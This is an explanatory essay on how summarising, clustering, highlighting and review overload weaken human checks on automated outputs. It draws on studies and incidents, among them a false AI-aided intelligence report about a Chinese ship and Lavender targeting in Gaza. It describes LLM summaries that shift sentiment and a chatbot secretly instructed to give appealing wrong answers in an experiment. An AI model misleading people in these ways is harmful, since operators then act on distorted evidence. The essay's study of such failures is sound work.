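A summary may keep every fact and still change how good or bad the situation sounds. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. The summary's sentiment differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. About 6% of summaries also focused noticeably more on the beginning of the source, which is a problem when a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint.

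These figures are rough. Another language model classified the sentiment, so some apparent changes may be classification errors, and all four models are old or small. Alessa and colleagues infer an effect on readers from earlier research, which found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

A more recent study, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. It described the same odds as either a gain or a loss, for example an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32% of cases. It almost never flipped between yes and no, but often moved between one of these and "uncertain". Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that answers to the loss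 version presented more risk, rating them 3.51 on a five-point scale, against 3.24 for the gain version.

The wording of a summary matters when another program uses it as input. If the first program writes "20% chance of failure" instead of "80% chance of success", the second may give more cautious advice, and the operator will see a difference that has no basis in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues reduced such changes from 34% to 7% in a smaller test by putting the probabilities into a standard form.

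### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that AI processing had nearly led to a military confrontation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

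Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on public sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

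According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the report as regular intelligence. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, found the mistake and called the operation off. CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

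The first use of AI produced a false conclusion. The second may not have added any error, but it put the conclusion in the standard format of an official report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. Once a chatbot's answer is in that format, readers can no longer see that it began as a machine's inference, which was obvious on the analyst's screen.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparently textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without enough checking. It fits the officials less well, because they apparently did not know at first that AI was involved and trusted a type of document that usually deserves trust. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told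 Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their doubts about sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data come from.

Intelligence reports also concealed doubt before AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished reports usually leave out their sources' biases and the other explanations the analyst considered. Its authors build intelligence programmes and propose a replacement for the traditional report, so they have an interest in stressing its faults. Still, the ship report suggests AI can make this weakness more dangerous by letting one person quickly turn a guess into an official-looking document.

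CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. In later accounts, Ynetnews reports that the system combined the public and secret information, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst supplied the mixture. If the chatbot found the secret material itself, the analyst may never have read the evidence. No public account shows whether the chatbot's first answer expressed any doubt that the second step then removed.

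It is also unclear how the officials found the error. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, but Keating writes that the CNN story does not explain it. The account depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment either. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials said no single set of rules governs how to check AI-generated information. Human control did stop this operation, but only after aircraft had taken off.

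### Clustering turns a near tie into a label

Summarising merges statements, while clustering merges items such as messages, attacks or radar contacts. Many clustering programs first calculate a graded membership for each item. For example, a program might assign an attack a probability of 0.52 of being the work of group A and 0.48 of being the work of group B. It then files the attack under A. This step, called hard assignment, discards the probabilities, as the "hostile" label did in the earlier threshold example.

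Suppose that ten attacks each have a membership of 0.52 in one cluster and 0.48 in another. If these figures are well calibrated, we should expect about five of the attacks to be misfiled (10 × 0.48 = 4.8). None of the ten looks doubtful, because each has the same label as an attack with a membership of 0.99.

The totals are even more misleading. An analyst who sees ten attacks by group A and none by group B may reasonably conclude that A is waging a campaign. Adding up the memberships instead gives 5.2 attacks for A and 4.8 for B, which doesn't support that conclusion. Each label was the best available guess, but because all ten guesses were A, counting them produced a false pattern.

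Keeping the numbers also reduces the work of checking. Suppose a folder contains 80 items with a membership of 0.98 and 20 with a membership of 0.55. The expected number of errors is 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.45 = 10.6, and the 20 doubtful items account for 9 of them. An analyst who can sort by membership can find about 85% of the errors by checking those 20 items, while one who sees only labels would have to check 85 items, on average, to find as many.

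Graded membership does not express every doubt. The figures 0.52 and 0.48 add up to 1 because the program assumes that every attack belongs to A or B. If a third group was responsible, both figures are wrong. Some common methods produce no probabilities. The k-means method, for instance, assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre, and the user chooses the number of groups in advance. If the user asks for five, it will normally produce five, even from random data.

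Operators often see clusters as patches of dots on a flat map, where nearby dots are supposed to represent similar items. Such maps have to distort the data. For example, if four documents are all equally different from one another, a flat map cannot show them accurately, because at most three dots can be equally far apart on a flat surface. The program must draw some pairs too close together or too far apart, and real collections have thousands of items that differ in hundreds of ways.

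Two popular mapping methods, t-SNE and UMAP, focus on keeping close neighbours together, so the gaps between clusters may mean very little, and t-SNE can produce convincing clusters from random data. Jeon and colleagues' review of published research, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025), found that analysts often use these maps to judge how clusters relate to one another, which the maps do not reliably show. An operator who sees two distant clusters may therefore believe in a sharp division that the program largely created.

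### Track numbers on the USS Vincennes

When two ships each detect an aircraft, military software has to determine whether they have detected the same one, which is a clustering problem. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. The ships shared their data, and the system correctly recognised the two tracks as one aircraft and kept the number 4131. The number 4474 was then free, and it was reassigned to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. According to Fisher and Kingma's 2001 paper on data quality, the captain asked about 4474 shortly before firing and was told that it was descending, while the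 airliner was actually climbing.

On this account, the merge was correct, but the display hid it. Someone who remembered the old number had no obvious sign that it now belonged to another aircraft, and could use it to look up accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, instead attributed the false reports of a descent to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data by crew members who expected an attack. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had climbed steadily and that the combat system had worked as designed. The inquiry also found that the crew probably believed the aircraft was military because an operator had apparently left the identification equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

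The reused track number could explain a wrong answer to the captain's question. It does not explain why the aircraft was mistaken for a fighter, and it is a weaker explanation for why a crew member repeatedly announced that the aircraft was losing altitude. It is therefore a plausible contributing cause. The disaster later led the Navy to fund research into displays that help crews consider other explanations. A simpler precaution would be to keep an old track number out of use for a while after a merge.

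### The case for condensing

Analysts without a summary can seldom read every source. At three minutes each, 400 reports would take 20 hours to read. An analyst can read 160 in an eight-hour shift, and the 240 left unread may include the only report of a damaged bridge. The data processing inequality compares a summary with all of its sources, so it does not show that a summary of 400 reports is worse than the 160 that a tired analyst can read.

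Long AI output creates the same difficulty. Lindberg, in *the abstraction dial*, describes accepting AI-generated work without reading it because there was too much to read. A human was in the loop in principle, but could not practically validate everything. Lindberg's answer is to create temporary aids for examining what AI agents have done. These aids also condense the work.

A summary can condense an article without broadening its claims. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the experts' summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the full articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The experts left out most of each article but generally kept the limits on its findings.

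A useful test is whether an omitted detail could change the decision. For the northern bridge, the flood could change it, but the informant's hearsay probably could not. A better summary would be "Bridge standing nine days ago; floods since then; patrol could not reach it." This is thirteen words instead of six, but it gives the commander a reason to ask for a new photograph before sending the lorries.

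## Highlighting: what people see and what they miss

Highlighting leaves the unmarked items on the screen, where the operator can still read them. This makes it look safer than summarising, but people may stop looking at the unmarked items.

### From a score to a mark

A highlighter gives each item a score, such as the estimated chance that a message reports damage to a bridge. Hard highlighting marks only the items that score above a threshold. Soft highlighting varies the strength of the mark with the score, so a message at 0.9 might have a darker background than one at 0.6.

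Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages matter, and that a hard highlighter marks 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It marks 90 + 495 = 585 messages, of which about 15% matter. At ten seconds a message, an operator would need almost 28 hours to read everything but less than 100 minutes to read the marked messages. However, an operator who reads only the marked messages will miss the ten important ones that the highlighter didn't mark.

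Looking for those ten is discouraging because they are scattered among 9,415 unmarked messages, and reading a random thousand would turn up about one. The designer can lower the threshold to miss fewer such messages, but more of the marks will then be false. The table compares the example with a stricter and a looser setting.

| Threshold | Important messages marked | Other messages marked | Share of marks that matter | Important messages left unmarked |
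|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 99 | 41% | 30 |
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Loose | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 2 |

Reading the marked messages takes almost six hours with the loose setting. As with the "hostile" label, the best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false mark.

### How a mark changes attention

People often miss things they have looked at. Earlier eye-tracking research on chest X-rays found that radiologists looked directly and at length at about 65% of the tumours they missed, but did not recognise them. A mark that only drew the eye would therefore help less than one that also made the target easier to recognise.

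*Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) tested whether a circle does this. Five radiology residents rated how likely a tumour was in each of 40 chest images, half of which contained a faint simulated tumour. The researchers scored the ratings by the chance that a resident rates a random image with a tumour as more suspicious than a random image without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

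The residents scored 0.50 when they searched each image freely for 15 seconds. They scored 0.61 when two lines showed them where to look before the image appeared for a fifth of a second, and 0.77 when the image also had a circle around that place. Half of the circled places had no tumour, so the circle was not evidence of one. In a second experiment, four other residents did about as well with a fifth of a second as with two seconds, and the circle still helped.

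Performance also improved as the researchers hid more of the image outside the circled area. This suggests that a circle helps by reducing interference from the surroundings, which would also explain why the residents detected tumours outside the circle less well than those inside it. This comparison does not show how many of the outside tumours they would have found with no circle.

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 2012 experiment by Drew and colleagues that included a condition without marks. People searched for a letter T among Ls, behind cloudy noise that resembled a mammogram. A simulated tool marked possible targets, with a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%. With the marks, people detected targets better in marked places and worse elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that they also searched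 a smaller area.

Marks can slow people down. In a study of colon scans, they drew radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner but made the scans take longer to read, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015).

### What happened with marked mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks places on medical images that may be abnormal. Kneusel and Mozer summarise two experiments by Zheng and colleagues with radiologists. In the 2001 experiment, a tool that marked 90% of the targets and averaged one false mark for every two images improved performance. Less accurate tools made performance worse, mainly because radiologists missed more of the unmarked targets. In the 2004 experiment, marks that appeared together with the image also made performance worse, but marks that appeared after an initial reading had little effect.

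*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides the most detailed evidence on unmarked cancers. Twenty British specialists in breast screening read 60 sets of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and decided which women to recall for more tests. The researchers had chosen many cancers that the software had missed. The specialists recalled surprisingly few of the women with these cancers, so the researchers gave the same cases without the software's marks to 19 other specialists to find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

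| How the software had marked the cancer | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| In the right place (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Not at all (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The unmarked cancers were harder, since even specialists working without marks recalled fewer than half of them. But the 25-point gap between the groups suggests that the absence of marks also misled people. Kneusel and Mozer cite this study as showing that a mark in the wrong place causes twice as many misses as no mark, but its figures suggest the opposite.

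The comparison has weaknesses. Specialists were not randomly assigned to see the marks, so the groups may have differed in skill. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but when Alberdi and colleagues left these out, the group with marks still made significantly fewer correct decisions on the cancers the software had not marked (33%, against 54% for the group without marks). The group with marks had also used the software in an earlier trial, where the software missed only about a third of the cancers. Nobody told them that it missed two thirds in this study, so they may have relied on it about as much as its earlier performance justified.

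The specialists who made these omission errors were not necessarily inattentive. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some stopped searching too early, while others saw something odd and took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. The software put about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so a case without any seemed especially safe. Patient Care Online reports a study by Taplin and colleagues that supports the second explanation. Radiologists in the study were less likely to follow up a visible lesion when the software left it unmarked than when they worked without the software.

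Whether marks do more good than harm depends on how many targets the tool marks. If it marks a share s of them, and people detect g percentage points more of the marked targets and l points fewer of the unmarked ones, the net change is

s × g − (1 − s) × l

When l is 25, as in the British study, a tool that marks 90% of targets helps overall if it improves detection of the marked ones by more than 2.8 points. A tool that marks only half of the targets has to improve detection of the marked ones by more than 25 points.

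Manufacturers' headline figures can overstate how well software marks the cancers that radiologists miss. Earlier evaluations of the software in the British study found that it marked about 90% of cancers. But *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found that the software marked only 16 of 31 cancers on earlier mammograms that had passed as clear. These are the cases where radiologists most need help. Even so, the 19 radiologists in that study identified 42% of the cancers with the marks and 32% without them. They also recalled more women who did not have cancer, 24% compared with 17%, and the recall rate rose for all 19 radiologists.

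The results for whole programmes are less encouraging. The earlier British trial, with 50 readers, found no significant average effect. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of its data found gains and losses, hidden in the average, that varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Kneusel and Mozer also cite a large 2016 study by Lehman and colleagues, in which the software did not improve practising radiologists' accuracy on any measure.

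These mammography tools all predate current AI, and a tool that leaves fewer targets unmarked has fewer chances to cause this harm. Newer programs that mark small growths on chest X-rays are already on sale. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that many studies have measured how these programs affect accuracy and reading time, but few have measured how they change the way radiologists search. The pathologists in the 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues sometimes followed a recent program's wrong estimates, but each estimate covered a whole image, so the experiment cannot show whether people neglect unmarked parts. There is some evidence that showing the marks later helps. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found fewer misses when people searched before they saw the marks.

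### Soft highlighting

Kneusel and Mozer expected soft marks to help because people could see when the tool's confidence was low and combine its signal with their own search. Readers can evidently use a graded signal. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, nine readers could click on a suspicious place to see the software's malignancy rating. Their sensitivity rose from 25% to 35%, and their reading time did not increase significantly.

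Kneusel and Mozer ran seven experiments with paid online participants. In the first four, people searched a grid of handwritten digits for the digit 2, and the researchers simulated the tool so that they could control its quality. Each digit received a random score between 0 and 1, which tended to be higher for 2s than for other digits. The higher the score, the darker the digit. For scores x between 0 and 1, the probability densities were

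- θxᶿ⁻¹ for a 2
- θ(1 − x)ᶿ⁻¹ for any other digit

If θ is 1, the scores are pure noise, and the tool improves as θ rises. One of the weakest tools had a θ of 1.5. Suppose that it works on a grid of 100 digits with ten 2s. A hard threshold at 0.5 would mark 6 or 7 of the 2s and about 32 other digits, so only 17% of the marks would be right. But the marked digits are not equally doubtful. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a digit with score x is a 2:

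odds = (10 / 90) × (x / (1 − x))⁰·⁵

A digit with a score of 0.95 has about a 33% chance of being a 2, while one with a score of 0.55 has an 11% chance. Soft marks let people start with the darkest digits, whereas hard marks make both digits look the same. The scores can be useful for ranking digits even though they are poorly calibrated.

In the first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s, with no shading or with shading from one of six tools. Better tools led to faster searches. Even the tool with a θ of 1.5 seemed to help. With it, people found 54% of the 2s in half the allotted time, compared with 49% without shading. But some other comparisons for this tool showed no reliable benefit, and Kneusel and Mozer admit that they searched the data for differences.

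In the second experiment, 37 people searched for a single 2 among 49 or 100 digits. Shading reduced the extra time they needed for the larger grid, which suggests that it guided their search. The reduction was clearly reliable only for the better of two tools.

The third experiment (41 people) compared soft and hard marks from three weak tools. To make the comparison fair, both kinds of marks used darker and paler digits, but the hard marks had only two shades. People found more 2s with soft marks, with a small to medium advantage.

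In the fourth experiment, 31 people searched for zero to two targets and decided when to stop. Better shading made them faster and, when there were two targets, reduced misses. They seemed to do worse with random shading than with no shading. This experiment did not include hard marks, so it cannot show whether shading or hard marks lead to fewer misses.

The last three experiments used satellite photographs and a real neural network trained to find McDonald's restaurants. Hard marks were red boxes around likely places, and soft marks were red shading that became stronger with the network's confidence.

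| Experiment | Measure | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: every photograph has a restaurant (84 people) | Wrong clicks per photograph | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 6: some have none, and a buzzer follows each wrong click (90 people) | Restaurants found | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| 7: some have none, and feedback comes only after the answer (90 people) | Restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |

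In the fifth experiment, people who tried both kinds of mark found the restaurant in an average of 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. In the sixth, a restaurant had no box if the network's confidence in it was below 0.5. People found these restaurants more often with shading than with boxes or no marks. They were no worse at finding them with boxes than with no marks, whereas in several of the medical studies marks made people worse at finding unmarked targets. But shading slowed people down on photographs with no restaurant, which took them 11.3 seconds to finish, compared with 9.6 with boxes.

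The most cautious conclusion comes from the seventh experiment, in which both kinds of mark led to more false alarms. On a measure that combines correct finds with false alarms, shading was only marginally better than boxes (2.60 against 2.45). People with either kind of mark did better on this measure than people without marks (2.07) or the network alone (about 2.1 to 2.2).

The evidence therefore favours soft marks for fairly simple tasks. The participants were novices at reading satellite images, and Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would benefit. Two thirds of the photographs in the last two experiments contained a restaurant, whereas cancer is rare in screening. In the fifth experiment, 205 of the 289 people who enrolled did not finish, about half of them because the researchers rejected anyone who switched to another window. Boxes and shading also look different in ways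 unrelated to confidence, so part of the advantage in the satellite experiments may come from the shading itself.

### Marks on code and search answers

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token, it calculates a generation probability, which is how likely that token is given the surrounding text. Highlighting the improbable tokens could show people where the model may be wrong.

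*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three short programs written by the model Codex. One had no marks, one had marks on the least probable tokens, and one had marks on the tokens that people were most likely to edit. The researchers predicted these edits by first asking other programmers to correct the same code, then marking the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of text.

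One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit-based method marked only this zero, while the probability-based method marked correct words such as "if" and "return". A token may be improbable because the model had many correct ways to continue. A new variable, for example, could have dozens of sensible names. A model can also assign high probability to a wrong token, and the probability-based method then leaves the error unmarked.

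| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based marks than with probability-based ones, but the advantage of edit-based marks over no marks was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed and in workload, measured with a shortened NASA-TLX, could be due to chance. The time limit makes the results harder to interpret, because 70% of programmers reached it when they had no marks or probability-based marks.

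The programmers also responded differently to the two kinds of mark. They left 35% of tokens with edit-based marks unchanged, while programmers who saw the same tokens unmarked left 54% unchanged. For probability-based marks the figures were 74% and 77%, so these marks had almost no effect. One programmer saw so many of these marks that they became "noise", and ignored them all.

The edit-based method had an unusual advantage because its predictions came from people who had already corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected, and would do so less accurately. Even accurate marks may encourage people to stop early. Deleting the zero made the base 7 program pass every test, but the program still failed in one special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based marks submitted it in that state, about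 the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it faster. These numbers are too small to show that the marks caused the difference in speed.

Generation probabilities worked much better in an experiment on AI search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 online workers to find out which car in each of three pairs had more cargo space for its length. GPT-3, a language model, answered the workers' questions. Some workers saw plain answers, some saw measurements in red if their generation probability was 50% or less, and some saw those measurements in red and the more probable ones in green.

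In the third task, the model's first answer often gave the wrong cargo space. Only 26% of workers with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The marks led people to check, which took longer. Workers with plain answers asked 2.2 questions on average, while the other groups asked 3.0 and 3.6.

The researchers set up the task so that wrong measurements would tend to have low probabilities. They gave the model the correct figures for every question except the first one in the third task, which made its other answers accurate and confident. The experiment shows that people respond to marks that coincide with errors, but it doesn't show that generation probabilities reliably produce such marks. It also didn't test what people do when a wrong figure is green, which may be the more dangerous case. More than 40% of the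 workers still chose the wrong car.

### What a mark has to predict

The code and search results probably differ for two reasons. The search task had a favourable setup. Also, a car has only one correct cargo space, so probability spread across several numbers is a sign of uncertainty about the fact, whereas several variable names can all be correct. A low generation probability is useful only where improbable text is more likely to be wrong.

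Highlighting should mark the items where checking would change what the operator does. In the code experiment, these were the parts likely to be edited. In a search for cancers or damaged bridges, they are likely targets, preferably ones the operator would otherwise miss. Kneusel and Mozer expect the greatest benefit when people and software have different strengths. Their network was probably better at judging the details of roofs and car parks, while people knew that restaurants tend to be on main roads.

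Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and two tools each mark 80. Tool A marks the same 80 the radiologist would have found, so it adds nothing. Tool B is equally sensitive, but it marks the 20 the radiologist would have missed and 60 of the others. With B, the radiologist could find all 100 if they still found the 20 that B leaves unmarked. If their detection of those 20 fell by 25 points, as in the British study, they would miss five and find 95.

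## Overload: what happens when there is more to check than time allows

Even well-chosen marks help only if someone has time to examine what they point to. Software often produces findings faster than people can check them, so people have to judge most of them without looking at the evidence.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and ten reviewers are always on duty. Together they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, they can check 360 recommendations, or 36% of the total. They must approve or reject the other 640 by relying on the tool's output, even if the screen shows how uncertain each recommendation is.

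In general, the share that people can check is

share = (n × T) / (N × c)

up to a maximum of 100%, where n is the number of reviewers on duty, T is the number of minutes in the period, N is the number of recommendations and c is the number of minutes a check takes. Checking everything would require 28 reviewers on duty instead of ten. A faster tool makes the problem worse. If it made 2,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers would still complete 360 checks, but these would cover only 18%.

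The daily average also hides busy periods. If 500 of the 1,000 recommendations arrive within six hours and cannot wait, the reviewers can check only 90 of them, even if the night that follows is quiet.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that a proper check always finds the error. The number of errors the reviewers catch then depends on how they use their time.

| What the reviewers do | Errors caught |
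|---|---|
| Check 360 recommendations at random | 36 |
| Check the 360 least confident ones, if these contain 80 of the errors | 80 |
| Spend 14.4 minutes on each, if a short check finds one error in five | 20 |
| Approve everything unread | 0 |

If reading the tool's own explanation takes 14 minutes, reviewers who give every recommendation a short check never reach the original evidence. This approach may still look the most diligent, because a person has opened every file. Formal control is the same in all four cases, since a person decides on every recommendation.

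### How people adapt

Overloaded people may check only a sample, approve by default or ignore alerts. They tend to default to whatever takes the least effort, which means approving a decision that software has drafted or dismissing a warning that interrupts them. The same shortage of time can therefore cause overreliance on one tool and under-reliance on another.

Doctors often dismiss warnings from their record systems. Many people attribute this to alert fatigue, the loss of responsiveness that comes with too many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations: that clinicians have too much to process at once, and that they gradually stop noticing a familiar alert.

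The results favoured the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. This suggests that removing repeats would help more than redesigning the alert to look new. However, the study measured acceptance, and clinicians may have been right to reject some of the alerts.

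Other duties also reduce checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments in which people monitored automation that occasionally failed. People missed failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not prevent it. Skitka's students also had to divide their attention, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched the gauges.

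Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people with only one task, so multitasking does not fully explain it. They proposed that the bias depends on how hard the output is to verify. If so, an operator with nothing else to do may still accept a wrong answer when checking it means comparing several documents.

The time an output takes to check also affects which outputs are worth checking first, so a display that ranks them by doubt alone can lead reviewers to check the wrong ones. If outputs of one kind each have a probability p of being wrong and take c minutes to check, a reviewer checking them will find an average of 60 × p / c errors an hour. Suppose one kind of output is wrong 10% of the time and takes 40 minutes to check, while another is wrong 5% of the time and takes five minutes. The reviewer will find 0.15 errors an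 hour among the first kind and 0.6 among the second. The first kind should be checked first only if its errors do more than four times as much harm.

### What happens when a clock is running

Experiments on time limits have produced mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, the pathology experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

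Without the program, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had unlimited time and 15.3 points with the countdown. With the program, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2 points, so the program seems to have reduced the loss of accuracy from the time limit. The experts also gave its advice more weight when they were rushed. If the program's estimate was ten points higher, their final estimate rose by about 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it.

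This extra weight is harmful when the program is wrong. When bad advice overturned a correct judgement, the average error was 19 points without the countdown and 28 points with it, though each average comes from only 19 judgements, too few to be precise. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than from a time limit on each one.

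Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the effect of time pressure on people using a chatbot. They gave participants seven reasoning problems, each with an appealing wrong answer. Participants could consult the chatbot, which was based on the language model GPT-4o, but hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the appealing wrong answer to others.

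In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those without the assistant solved 46% of the problems, while those with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

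The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem and the others unlimited time. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article that discusses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Gupta (2026) reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure is in the paper on the experiment, but it is easy to misread. People who consulted the faulty assistant followed it about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%).

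The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pooled all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments. It compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the problem, leaving out those who rejected it but still got the problem wrong. The table shows all three outcomes. The figures for no time limit are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded changes the paper reports.

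| When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| They followed it | 76% | 80% |
| They rejected it and solved the problem | 18% | 6% |
| They rejected it but still got the problem wrong | 6% | 14% |

The share of people who followed the assistant rose only from about 76% to 80%, but the share who successfully corrected it fell from about 18% to 6.2%. The odds of following it rather than successfully correcting it therefore roughly tripled, from 4.2 to 12.9. The paper's own estimate of this increase is a factor of 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

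The time limit mainly reduced the number of people who found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Some may have run out of time, since the researchers counted unanswered problems as wrong. The limit also reduced correct answers from 47% to 33% on problems where people had no assistant. An operator under time pressure may therefore recognize that a recommendation is wrong but be unable to work out what to do instead. Counting how often people reject the tool's output would not reveal this failure.

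### Targeting at high speed

Military targeting shows how much more work a few people can handle with software. The Maven Smart System is US military software that combines data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That earlier cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

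The claim rests largely on interviews with people involved in developing and using the system, and the 20-person cell achieved this result during exercises. Probasco does not publish error rates or the time people spent checking each target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison but cites the same earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation.

The effect on human control depends on what the other 1,980 people used to do. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with many inefficiencies and opportunities for error. If most of the staff were collecting data and passing on requests, software could replace them without reducing the human judgement involved, and might prevent copying mistakes. If some of them were also examining the evidence independently, the smaller cell has lost those checks. The public figures don't show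 which was the case.

Army leaders also hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Probasco does not specify how many people would share the work, but if 20 people divided it evenly, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions may be easy and need less time.

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. Cooper also said that AI tools can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Like Hegseth's assurance to the Senate, Cooper's remarks don't specify how much of the saved time people can spend examining the evidence.

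The most detailed allegations about short reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham that drew on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

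Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or almost 24,700 hours at 40 minutes each. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would be on it by mistake. Checking only whether the target was male would catch very few of these errors.

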